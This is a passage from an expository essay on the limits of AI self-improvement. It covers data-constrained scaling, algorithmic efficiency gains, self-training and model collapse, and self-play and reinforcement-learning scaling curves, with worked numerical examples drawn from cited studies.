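fresh tokens, where $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant. The first repeats are almost as good as new text, later ones add less and less, and the total never exceeds $U(1+R^{*})$.

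In practice, too much repetition makes a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, making as many as 16 passes over the data. They got a better fit by counting repeated tokens as fresh and adding a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes details of its training text that don't carry over to new text. The simplest version of the penalty is

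$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U},$$

so a model ten times as large pays ten times the penalty for each extra pass. Their full version grows even faster, with every pass doing more damage than the last.

They then tested the model size and number of passes that each formula gave as best, using 500 million unique tokens and the same compute each time. The Chinchilla law, which does not account for overfitting, gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes, and the resulting loss was 3.02 (converted from the perplexity they report). Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 passes, for a loss of 2.96. Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, for a loss of 2.88.

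Weight decay makes repetition less harmful by pulling a network's parameters towards zero during training, which makes memorizing harder. Ten times the usual amount cut the penalty coefficient $P$ by about 70%. With 250 million different tokens, doubling the compute raised the loss slightly at the usual setting, from 3.13 to 3.14, but lowered it from 3.08 to 3.01 at the stronger setting. An agent short of data can therefore get nothing from extra compute until it changes how it learns.

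Kim and colleagues wanted to know how far this can go if compute is free. They fixed a dataset of 200 million tokens and improved the training method in stages. For each stage they trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, fitted a power law, and estimated the loss that the method would reach with unlimited size:

| Method | Loss | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 (measured) | 1 |
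| Weight decay up to 30 times the usual amount | 3.43 (estimated limit) | 2.3 times |
| The same, plus averaging many separately trained models | 3.17 (estimated limit) | 5.2 times |

The averaging in the last row, called ensembling, may help because models trained from different random starting points learn different features of the same text. The estimated limits rely heavily on extrapolation, especially the one in the last row, which is the limit of a curve fitted to other limits. But the largest ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched a 3.75-fold increase in data.

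An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, so they also tried distillation, training one small model on the original text and text that the ensemble had generated. A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57, an ensemble of eight had 3.32, and the distilled model, no larger than the first, had 3.36.

For larger datasets, the power laws for all three methods had nearly the same exponent, about 0.23 to 0.24, and nearly the same floor, about 1.9. If these fits are right, unlimited compute would remove about a third of the excess loss at 200 million tokens, but halving what remains would still take about 19 times the data. Switching to the better method has roughly the same effect as multiplying the dataset by a constant factor, and returns from further data diminish just as quickly.

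The gain can look larger on other tests. When an existing model was trained further on mathematical text, an ensemble given 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, against 39.2% for a model given 73 billion. This comparison overstates how much data the ensemble saves, because the model given 73 billion tokens used the original training settings. Reducing the batch size, the amount of text processed before each update, had alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

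Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, have since found another method, in which the model is also trained to predict text from inputs with some words hidden. They estimate that this helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. All of these experiments use small models and datasets, and Lovelace and colleagues caution that their exponents may not hold at the scale of leading models.

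### Better algorithms as extra compute

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less compute or data. Researchers usually describe it as a multiplier $m$ on compute:

$$L = E + K\,(mC)^{-\gamma}.$$

Making a method three times as efficient has the same effect as tripling the compute. It moves the agent further along the curve without changing the curve's shape. If an agent's algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then with a fixed budget and an exponent of 0.178, its excess loss would fall by 18% a year and halve every 3.5 years.

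The figure of about three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach the same performance fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, or about 22,000 over the whole period. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this may be ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to use more compute.

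In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions account for the factor of 22,000. They took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and removed its improvements one at a time. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that together they would make training 21.7 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. The measured gain was only a factor of 7.9 because the improvements overlap.

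The missing gains seem to appear only at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both types of network at a range of sizes, the transformer's loss fell with a steeper exponent, so the multiplier grows with compute. If the old method has an exponent of 0.08 and the new one 0.10, measured from the same floor, the old method's compute has to grow as the 1.25th power of the new one's to match its loss. Each tenfold increase in the new method's compute then makes its advantage 1.8 times as large.

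Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of about 350. Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann's team recommended was worth another 3.7, and everything else that they included about 2.6. The total is about 3,360. Here are the resulting rates alongside Ho's:

| What is compared | Efficiency gain per year |
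|---|---|
| Published language models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 times |
| Known inventions, at the growing compute of notable models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 times |
| The same inventions, at a fixed $10^{16}$ operations | About 1.3 times |
| Recent transformers against an LSTM | 1.6 times |
| The same recent transformers against a slightly older type of transformer | 1.0 (no growth) |

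The last two rows compare the same series of models with different baselines. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows every year because their compute does, but their advantage over the older transformer stays at a factor of 2. Someone using the LSTM as the baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in a period when nobody invented anything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures efficiency by the compute needed to reach a given level on a scale built from many benchmarks, rather than a given loss.

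The evidence that gains depend on scale is inconclusive. The networks in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure comes from extending their curves to far more compute. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had found only negligible changes in the exponents among published models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the question as settled.

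*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) is a newer example that supports the idea with a better test. It studies a method that enlarges the model during training. The method's advantage over ordinary training is a factor of 1.6 at $10^{20}$ operations and should reach 2.7 at $10^{25}$, a typical budget for a large model today. The researchers checked their curve by training a model with eight times the compute of any run used to fit it. The model's loss matched the prediction, but most of the range up to $10^{25}$ is still untested.

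Scale dependence matters a great deal for an agent that improves its own algorithms on fixed hardware. If better algorithms act as an ordinary multiplier on compute, the agent can keep moving along the curve as long as it finds them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the opposite extreme, in which better algorithms help only while the agent has enough compute to use them. The real situation is probably in between. An agent with little compute may also overlook the best methods because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, they can look unremarkable or even harmful in small experiments.

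### An early warning about cost

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), the economist Neil Thompson and colleagues warned that the cost of computing would soon hold deep learning back. They argued that if trends continued, important benchmark milestones would be impossible to reach, and the field would have to find methods that need less compute.

Developers found more efficient methods, but they also kept increasing training compute about fivefold a year, so the limit has not stopped them so far. The work on scale-dependent gains, which Thompson co-authored, suggests that these two responses are linked. If the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

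His group now draws a different conclusion from diminishing returns. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that developers with small budgets will catch up with the leaders. Suppose the leader always has ten times the compute of a smaller developer. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, when the smaller developer trains a model like Chinchilla, its excess loss is 0.157 nats and the leader's is 0.104, a gap of 0.053. Once both have a hundred times as much compute, the gap is 0.023. Even a leader whose compute grows faster can't stay far ahead, because its lead can never exceed the smaller developer's remaining excess loss.

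This applies to loss on a fixed kind of text, where both developers approach the same floor. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to think that differences in loss also reflect differences in ability. But in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which extends their model, whether the laggard catches up depends on the measure. Benchmark accuracy can't rise above 100%, so the laggard must eventually catch up on it, however quickly the leader improves.

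## Can a model improve by training on its own outputs?

An agent that has run out of fresh text can write more of its own. Kim's team improved a small model by training it on text from an ensemble, but the ensemble was a better predictor than the small model. A model trained only on its own outputs has no better predictor to learn from. Such models do improve, mostly in the first round or two, but they usually level off below what they would reach by training on correct answers.

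### Can computation add information?

The main objection to self-training comes from information theory. Let $M$ be a fact about the world, $X$ the data an agent has about it, and $Y$ anything the agent computes from $X$. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a friend watches a coin toss and reports it correctly 90% of the time. Her report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. If someone else passes it on, also with 90% accuracy, the message is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A perfect messenger would preserve all 0.53 bits, but no messenger can add to them. In the same way, a model's own text apparently can't contain more information about the world than the text it learned from.

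Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reply that this way of counting information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To count what a bounded observer can learn, they imagine sending someone a dataset $X$ as a program that captures its patterns, followed by whatever the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, they pick the one that makes the whole message shortest on average:

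$$P^\star = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

The length of this program in bits, $|P^\star|$, is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with that much compute can extract. The second part of the message looks random to that observer, and its length is the time-bounded entropy.

Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can both grow through computation alone. A pseudorandom number generator can stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits that no feasible program can distinguish from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited compute could try every seed, so for that observer the output contains only 256 bits of information. For a bounded observer, the output's time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. The proof assumes that secure generators exist. The output's epiplexity stays close to zero because it has no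 pattern that the bounded observer could learn.

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to find computations that produce something learnable. These are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbors. They took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models on 100 million tokens of data to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 only shifts the pattern and inverts it at each step, and the models learned it almost immediately. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly during training, and the epiplexity was high. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules, but the models had far more than 8 bits of structure to learn from rule 54.

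This refutes the blanket objection to self-training. Computing on old data can help a bounded agent draw conclusions it had missed. But it can't reveal facts that the data have no bearing on, such as what the town's radar would show. A model's own answers also contain mistakes, unlike the automaton's rows, which are all computed correctly. Finzi and colleagues add that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

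### Sharpening

One way a model can improve using its own answers is sharpening, or concentrating probability on the answers it already scores highly. Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed this explanation of self-improvement in 2024.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and two wrong answers with probability 0.3 each. It generates many pairs of answers, keeps only the pairs that match, and trains until it gives each answer as often as that answer appears in the kept pairs. Both answers in a pair are the same given answer with probability $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer, so the right answer's probability rises to $0.16/(0.16+0.09+0.09)$, or 0.47. Further rounds raise it to 0.61, 0.83 and 0.98, so the gains grow before they shrink.

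If the answer with probability 0.4 is wrong, the same procedure makes the model almost certain of it, and the probability of the right answer falls from 0.3 to about 0.01. Sharpening can therefore raise accuracy only to the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer was already right. An agent that repeats it becomes more confident on every question but learns no new answers.

### Judging better than producing

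A model can exceed that limit if it can recognize good answers that it rarely produces. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, when judging its own answers, accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 64% of the accepted answers are right, so a model that learned to imitate them would score 64%. If the acceptance rates stay the same, the score rises to 83%, 93% and 97% over the next three rounds.

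The judge will probably catch a smaller share of the mistakes in a second round, because those that remain are the ones it missed in the first. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a second round removes nothing and the model stays at 64%. Real models should fall somewhere between this case and one where the judge's errors are independent from round to round, so the independence of those errors matters as much as their number.

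In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) investigated where the gap comes from when the task is to recall facts. They taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to models from four families. The models consistently learned to recognize a fact before they could state it. The gap tended to close with more training, although it persisted throughout in one small model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the original ones collapsed, while recognition declined more gradually.

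For facts, the gap between what a model can recognize as correct and what it can produce consists largely of things it has half learned or half forgotten. Self-training might recover some of these, but a model that has learned its data thoroughly has less to recover. A model's judgment can also be out of date. After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from a computational gap, where finding a solution is harder than checking it, and an aesthetic gap, as when a reader recognizes great prose but can't write it.

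### A model of how the gains shrink

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn the gap into a prediction of how fast a model improves. Their model answers each question several times, scores its own answers, discards those with low scores, and trains on whichever remaining answer it finds most probable. They track two quantities. Solver uncertainty, $U_s$, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to an ordinary answer of its own. Verifier uncertainty, $U_v$, is the same average for the answers it selects. Lower is better for both, and they assume that the gap $G = U_s - U_v$ drives all improvement:

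$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b.$$

Here $t$ counts epochs, or passes through the questions. The strength of the drive is $E$, and $\alpha$, $\beta$, $k$ and $b$ are constants that they fit to the measurements. They take $\alpha$ to be larger than $\beta$, so the solver catches up with the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap alone, with the solution

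$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}.$$

The gap shrinks exponentially from its starting value $G_0$ toward $b/k$. Because the gap drives improvement, each epoch improves the model less than the one before.

For example, let $U_s$ start at 10 and $U_v$ at 6, with $b/k = 1$ and $\alpha = 2\beta$. The solver then ends at 4 and the verifier at 3. One fit, to a one-billion-parameter model with little previous training in mathematics, gave a decay rate $k(\alpha-\beta)$ of 0.244. At that rate, the first epoch lowers solver uncertainty by 1.30, the fifth by 0.49 and the tenth by 0.14. Ten epochs achieve 91% of the total possible reduction. The gains shrink by a constant proportion, as in Chalmers's example, so they add up to a limited total. Under a power law in compute, the gains would shrink more gradually and the loss would approach the irreducible loss,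 whereas here the limit is how well the model can judge its own work.

The exponential curves fit ten epochs of measurements on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with an $R^2$ above 0.9 for two sets of mathematics problems and two methods of scoring. Accuracy also rose, from 30% to 45% on competition problems and from 73% to 89% on grade-school ones. Accuracy was measured on the same problems used in training, though the training did not include the correct solutions.

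The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because many curves that level off would match ten points about as well. Uncertainty also measures a model's confidence rather than its accuracy, so sharpening lowers it even when the model's most probable answer is wrong. The rise in accuracy shows that sharpening wrong answers wasn't the main effect here, but the equations don't guarantee that.

The prediction that some of the gap will remain forever rests on an approximation. Sun and colleagues first assume that the drive vanishes only when the gap is zero, in which case the gap eventually closes. They then replace the unknown relationship between drive and gap with its tangent at the starting point, which can reach zero while the gap is still positive. If the drive were proportional to the square of the gap, progress under this approximation would stop at half the initial gap, but the actual gap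 would keep shrinking, roughly in proportion to $1/t$. A lasting gap is still plausible for tasks where checking is easier than solving, but it doesn't follow from the equations.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether better judgment raises the limit, by replacing some of the selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On the competition problems, this raised the final accuracy of Phi-4-mini by 1.2 percentage points and that of Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, by 3.4. On the easier problems, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 points and Llama lost 0.8. Most of these changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but their sizes don't fit it. On the competition problems, DeepSeek's answers improved Phi-4-mini's initial verifier accuracy by 5.9 points and Llama's by only 1.0, yet Llama's final accuracy rose more.

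### Three rounds of knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the possible improvement a model misses by relying on its own judgment. It uses puzzles about people who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. The task is to work out who is which from what they say about one another. Puzzles with more people are harder, and every puzzle has exactly one solution.

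The main experiments used Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, and unlabeled puzzles with two or three people. In each round:

1. The model answers every puzzle eight times.
2. It judges each answer 16 times. An answer counts as right if at least 60% of the verdicts say so, as wrong if at least 60% say that, and otherwise drops out. (The researchers also tried other thresholds.)
3. Training makes the answers that passed more probable relative to the ones that failed.

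For comparison, they ran some rounds with an oracle, which labels the model's answers by comparing them with the true solutions. Here is the accuracy in percent on new puzzles:

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Two rounds | 74.2 | 46.9 | 20.3 | 43.3 |
| Three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
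| One oracle round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One round, then one oracle round | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |

The overall gains from the three rounds were 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points. The third-round gain is doubtful because it is the best result from four thresholds, and the other three thresholds left the model below its score after two rounds.

Training on easy puzzles also improved the model on hard ones. Its accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people nearly doubled in two rounds of self-training, then stopped rising at about 20%. A single round of training with oracle labels after the first round of self-training raised it to 30%, although the oracle also labeled only puzzles with two or three people. Moving to puzzles with four or five people in the second round didn't help much more when the model judged its own answers. Its overall score was then 44.8%, compared with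 53.3% when the oracle labeled both stages.

The model was a poor judge of its own answers. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, barely better than chance. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. Its judgment improved along with its answers, but it still rejected more than a third of the correct answers, which left it with fewer good examples to train on.

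Qi and colleagues conclude that the training mainly sharpened the model. Three rounds raised its accuracy on a single try from 31% to 44%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 tries barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The 32-try score is less informative than it looks, because a puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, and random guessing would solve about 60% of all the puzzles within 32 tries. The results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, are better evidence because the answers are much harder to guess. The single-try score there rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, while the 32-try score rose only from 93.8% to 94.0%.

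One variant came close to the oracle. The model criticized and revised its answers instead of only judging them, and it learned from cases where it judged that a revision had turned a wrong answer into a right one. With 12 billion parameters, Gemma rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one oracle round, but with 1 billion it gained nothing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an influential earlier finding that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and can even make it worse. In the 4-billion-parameter model, one round of revision corrected 27 of 100 answers and spoiled 12 that had been right. Revision helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and on harder puzzles the smallest model corrected about as many as it spoiled.

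More self-generated data didn't make up for weak judgment. Qi and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 to 40,000 pairs of its own answers to questions from a large collection of reasoning problems. Scores generally rose up to 20,000 pairs and then flattened, and on two of the tests they fell slightly at 40,000. The researchers attribute this to repetitive examples and errors of judgment. Many of the training questions ask for proofs or explanations, where a flawed argument can look convincing. Even with 20,000 pairs, the changes in score on four mathematics tests ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 2.9.

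### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual loss of accuracy and variety when each generation of models trains on the outputs of the previous one. Random sampling is enough to cause it, even without bad judgment.

Suppose a model learns a town's 30% chance of rain from 1,000 real mornings. It then generates 1,000 imaginary mornings, a second model estimates the chance of rain from those, and so on. The first estimate is typically off by 1.4 percentage points. Each generation adds a new sampling error to the old ones, and no new real data corrects the errors. After 100 generations, the estimate is typically off by 14 points. If this continues long enough, one generation's mornings will by chance be all rainy or all dry, and every later model will predict only that weather.

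When models train on their own outputs, rare things disappear first. If one word in 1,000 is "radar", a random sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that only counts the words in a sample without "radar" will never produce it. If each new model trains on 1,000 words from the previous one, the chance that "radar" has vanished after ten generations is 84%.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, describes both effects with one formula. Let $P$ be the true distribution, $Q_t$ the distribution that the model has learned by round $t$, and $\alpha_t$ the share of training data that comes from outside the model. The next model learns to match

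$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

from a finite sample. Zenil originally claimed that if $\alpha_t$ tends to zero, the models must lose variety and drift away from the truth.

A steady supply of real data prevents this. If 100 of the 1,000 mornings in each round are real and new, every round removes a tenth of the accumulated error, and the estimate settles at a typical error of 3.3 points. This is worse than learning from 1,000 real mornings, but the estimate doesn't collapse. Zenil accepts that his result doesn't apply if the share of real data stays above some positive level.

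The original claim is too strong, because the share of real mornings can shrink toward zero without causing collapse. For example, each round could include 100 new real mornings and a growing number of imaginary ones, so that the hundredth round has 100 real mornings out of 10,000. The typical error would still settle at about 3.2 points, because larger samples contain less noise.

Keeping the old data also prevents collapse. If the first 1,000 real mornings stay in the training set and each generation adds 1,000 imaginary ones, the real share falls to 1% by the hundredth round. But each new batch is a smaller fraction of the data than the last, so it shifts the estimate less. The variances of these shifts are proportional to $1, 1/4, 1/9, \dots$, which add up to $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so the typical error never exceeds 1.9 points. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024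 that real models also avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data instead of replacing them. Keeping the old data protects what the agent has already learned but, by the data-processing inequality, adds no information about the weather.

Zenil's argument also assumes that the model is trained to match everything in its training data. Sun's and Qi's models were instead trained on selected answers, and they leveled off without collapsing even though they did all the selecting themselves. But they were trained for only three to ten rounds, so the results don't show what would happen after a hundred.

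Zenil completes his case against an intelligence explosion by arguing that a self-improving AI would need less and less outside input, so $\alpha_t$ would tend to zero. But he counts simulation results, feedback from an environment, and answers checked by an external verifier as outside input. An AI could get all of these without human help, so $\alpha_t$ need not tend to zero even if the AI becomes independent of people. Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the check on answers is most reliable. They rank formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, as the most reliable and a model's assessment of itself as the least.

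## How far does improvement go when answers can be checked?

An agent that grades its own answers can improve only as far as its judgment allows. With the rules of a game, a proof checker or a test suite, it can learn from results that don't depend on that judgment. Agents trained on such results have improved much more than agents that grade themselves, reaching perfect play in some games. Their gains also shrink, though often only after a slow start and then rapid improvement.

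### Self-play

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games. Its neural network, which started with random parameters, took a board position, suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to search possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program played against itself this way, and DeepMind trained the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle continued for millions of games.

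Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose steeply at first, and after 36 hours it passed the rating of the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its rating curve then flattened. DeepMind reached a higher rating with a larger network and 40 days of training, but that curve flattened as well.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how playing strength depends on compute. He used AlphaZero, a more general version of the same method, to train about 200 models on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. In a typical run, the agent played no better than random for a while, then improved quickly, then stopped improving. The strength of the best agent at each level of compute rose by about 500 Elo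 for every tenfold increase, until play was perfect.

This slope means that an agent's odds against a fixed opponent grow as the 1.25th power of its compute (500 divided by 400). An agent with twice its opponent's compute therefore wins about 70% of games, which Jones gives as roughly two thirds. He points out that the result is almost the same in a much simpler game, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. In that game, the player with twice the compute wins exactly two thirds of the time. Playing Hex may therefore amount to picking the best of many candidate strategies, much like the record-breaking model of self-improvement, although Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

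On the Elo scale, returns diminish steadily, because each gain of 500 points takes ten times the compute of the one before. Improvement also stops at perfect play, which an agent can reach on the 9×9 board in under three hours on one graphics card. Each step up in board size adds about 500 Elo to the distance between random and perfect play, and multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Perfect play on 9×9, six steps up from 3×3, therefore takes about 118,000 times as much compute as on 3×3.

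*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports the same pattern for Connect Four and Pentago, with similar exponents for the two games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extended the analysis to single-player video games by treating each test level as a match that the agent with the higher score wins. Strength rose by 241 Elo per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot, a shooting game, and by 224 in Craftax, a survival game. The fitted lines remained accurate when extrapolated to up to 100 times the compute. The average game score, which most researchers report, was much harder to extrapolate.

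But progress in Craftax was less regular than the straight line suggests. Over one range, the best model size fell as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues connect this to a known problem in which learning one skill interferes with learning another, because an agent's behavior determines what it experiences next. They conclude that scaling laws won't exist for every environment.

### How much one result can teach

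Suppose an agent passes a test with probability $p$. On average, the result can't tell it more than

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}.$$

At even odds this is 1 bit. If the agent passes only once in 1,000 attempts, a pass carries about 10 bits, but it hardly ever happens, and each failure carries only 0.0014 bits because the agent expected to fail. The average is

$$0.001 \times 9.97 + 0.999 \times 0.0014 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}.$$

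An agent that passes once in 1,000 attempts gets only 0.011 bits of information per attempt, and so does one that passes 999 times in 1,000. Either would need about 88 attempts to learn as much as from a single attempt at even odds. Pass-or-fail feedback is therefore least informative at the beginning and end of learning, which probably helps explain why so many of these curves are S-shaped.

Self-play largely avoids the problem of predictable results, which carry little information. The opponent is always as strong as the agent, so each game has close to even odds and its result gives nearly 1 bit of information. AlphaGo Zero got feedback on each move from its own search, in addition to the final result.

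Long tasks make the problem much worse. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and a task has 66 steps, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, and the result provides 0.011 bits of information on average. With 132 steps, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and the average falls to 0.00002 bits. Doubling the length of the task cuts the information per attempt by a factor of more than 500, while each attempt takes twice as long.

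Denser feedback changes this completely. If a checker identifies the first wrong step in the 66-step task, the agent learns about 4.7 bits. If the checker corrects each mistake so that the agent can continue, all 66 steps are informative, at 0.47 bits each, for a total of 31 bits. That is nearly 3,000 times as much as from the final result. (These figures assume that mistakes are independent of one another.)

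The same limit affects language models. Developers train them on checkable problems by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely if it earns a reward. In the usual method, GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and training favors the answers that scored above the group's average. If every answer fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem (Cai, Fang and colleagues, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). For a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, all the answers fail in 98% of groups of 16. When an answer succeeds, GRPO gives every step in it equal credit, including any bad steps (*Self-Evolution Reasoner*, 2026).

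Checking each step separately would help, but few problems have a reliable checker for each step. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes two alternatives, using simple rules to reward partial progress or a second model to score the intermediate reasoning. Running a second model takes compute that could be used for more attempts. Its scores can also be wrong, which brings back the weakness that external checks were supposed to remove.

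### Reinforcement learning on language models

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how far this training goes. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, tested it on 1,000 others, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

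$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. For their best recipe, ScaleRL, the ceiling was 0.61, and one of their comparisons put $B$ at about 2. With $B = 2$, the formula gives:

| Compute, in multiples of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Share of the total gain | Share gained per added unit of compute |
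|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.01 |

Returns rise at first and then fall quickly. The beginning of the curve is the least certain part, because most of the fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. The end is better tested, because Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and the extrapolation closely matched the pass rate up to 100,000.

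Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks as a power law in compute, $C^{-B}$. With $B = 2$, halving the gap takes only about 1.4 times the compute, compared with 49 times for halving excess loss in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The model therefore soon gets nearly all it can from this training and levels off at 61%, so the height of the ceiling matters more than how fast the model approaches it.

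The ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the training method, and Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise it. Computing the network's last layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the formula that turns rewards into updates also raised it a lot. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did using more problems per update. A much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

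These gains don't simply add up. When Khatri and colleagues removed the improvements from the finished recipe one at a time, the ceiling barely moved, and each removal mainly changed how fast the model approached it. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so small experiments can mislead an agent here too.

Whether a ceiling is visible depends on how long training lasts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line (with compute on a logarithmic scale) to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two fits were hardly distinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code leveled off. The predictions were good for mathematics and less reliable for coding and planning.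 A straight line can't continue forever, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

The returns also depend on what the model learned beforehand. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with a lower loss on the human games solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models trained on more games also improved faster. The best share of the total budget to use for reinforcement learning grew as the budget grew, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

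They found a similar pattern in a language model they trained on mathematical text. If this pattern holds generally, an agent whose answers can be checked is still limited by the supply of fresh text, because an agent with less text to learn from also improves less with each unit of reinforcement learning.

### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

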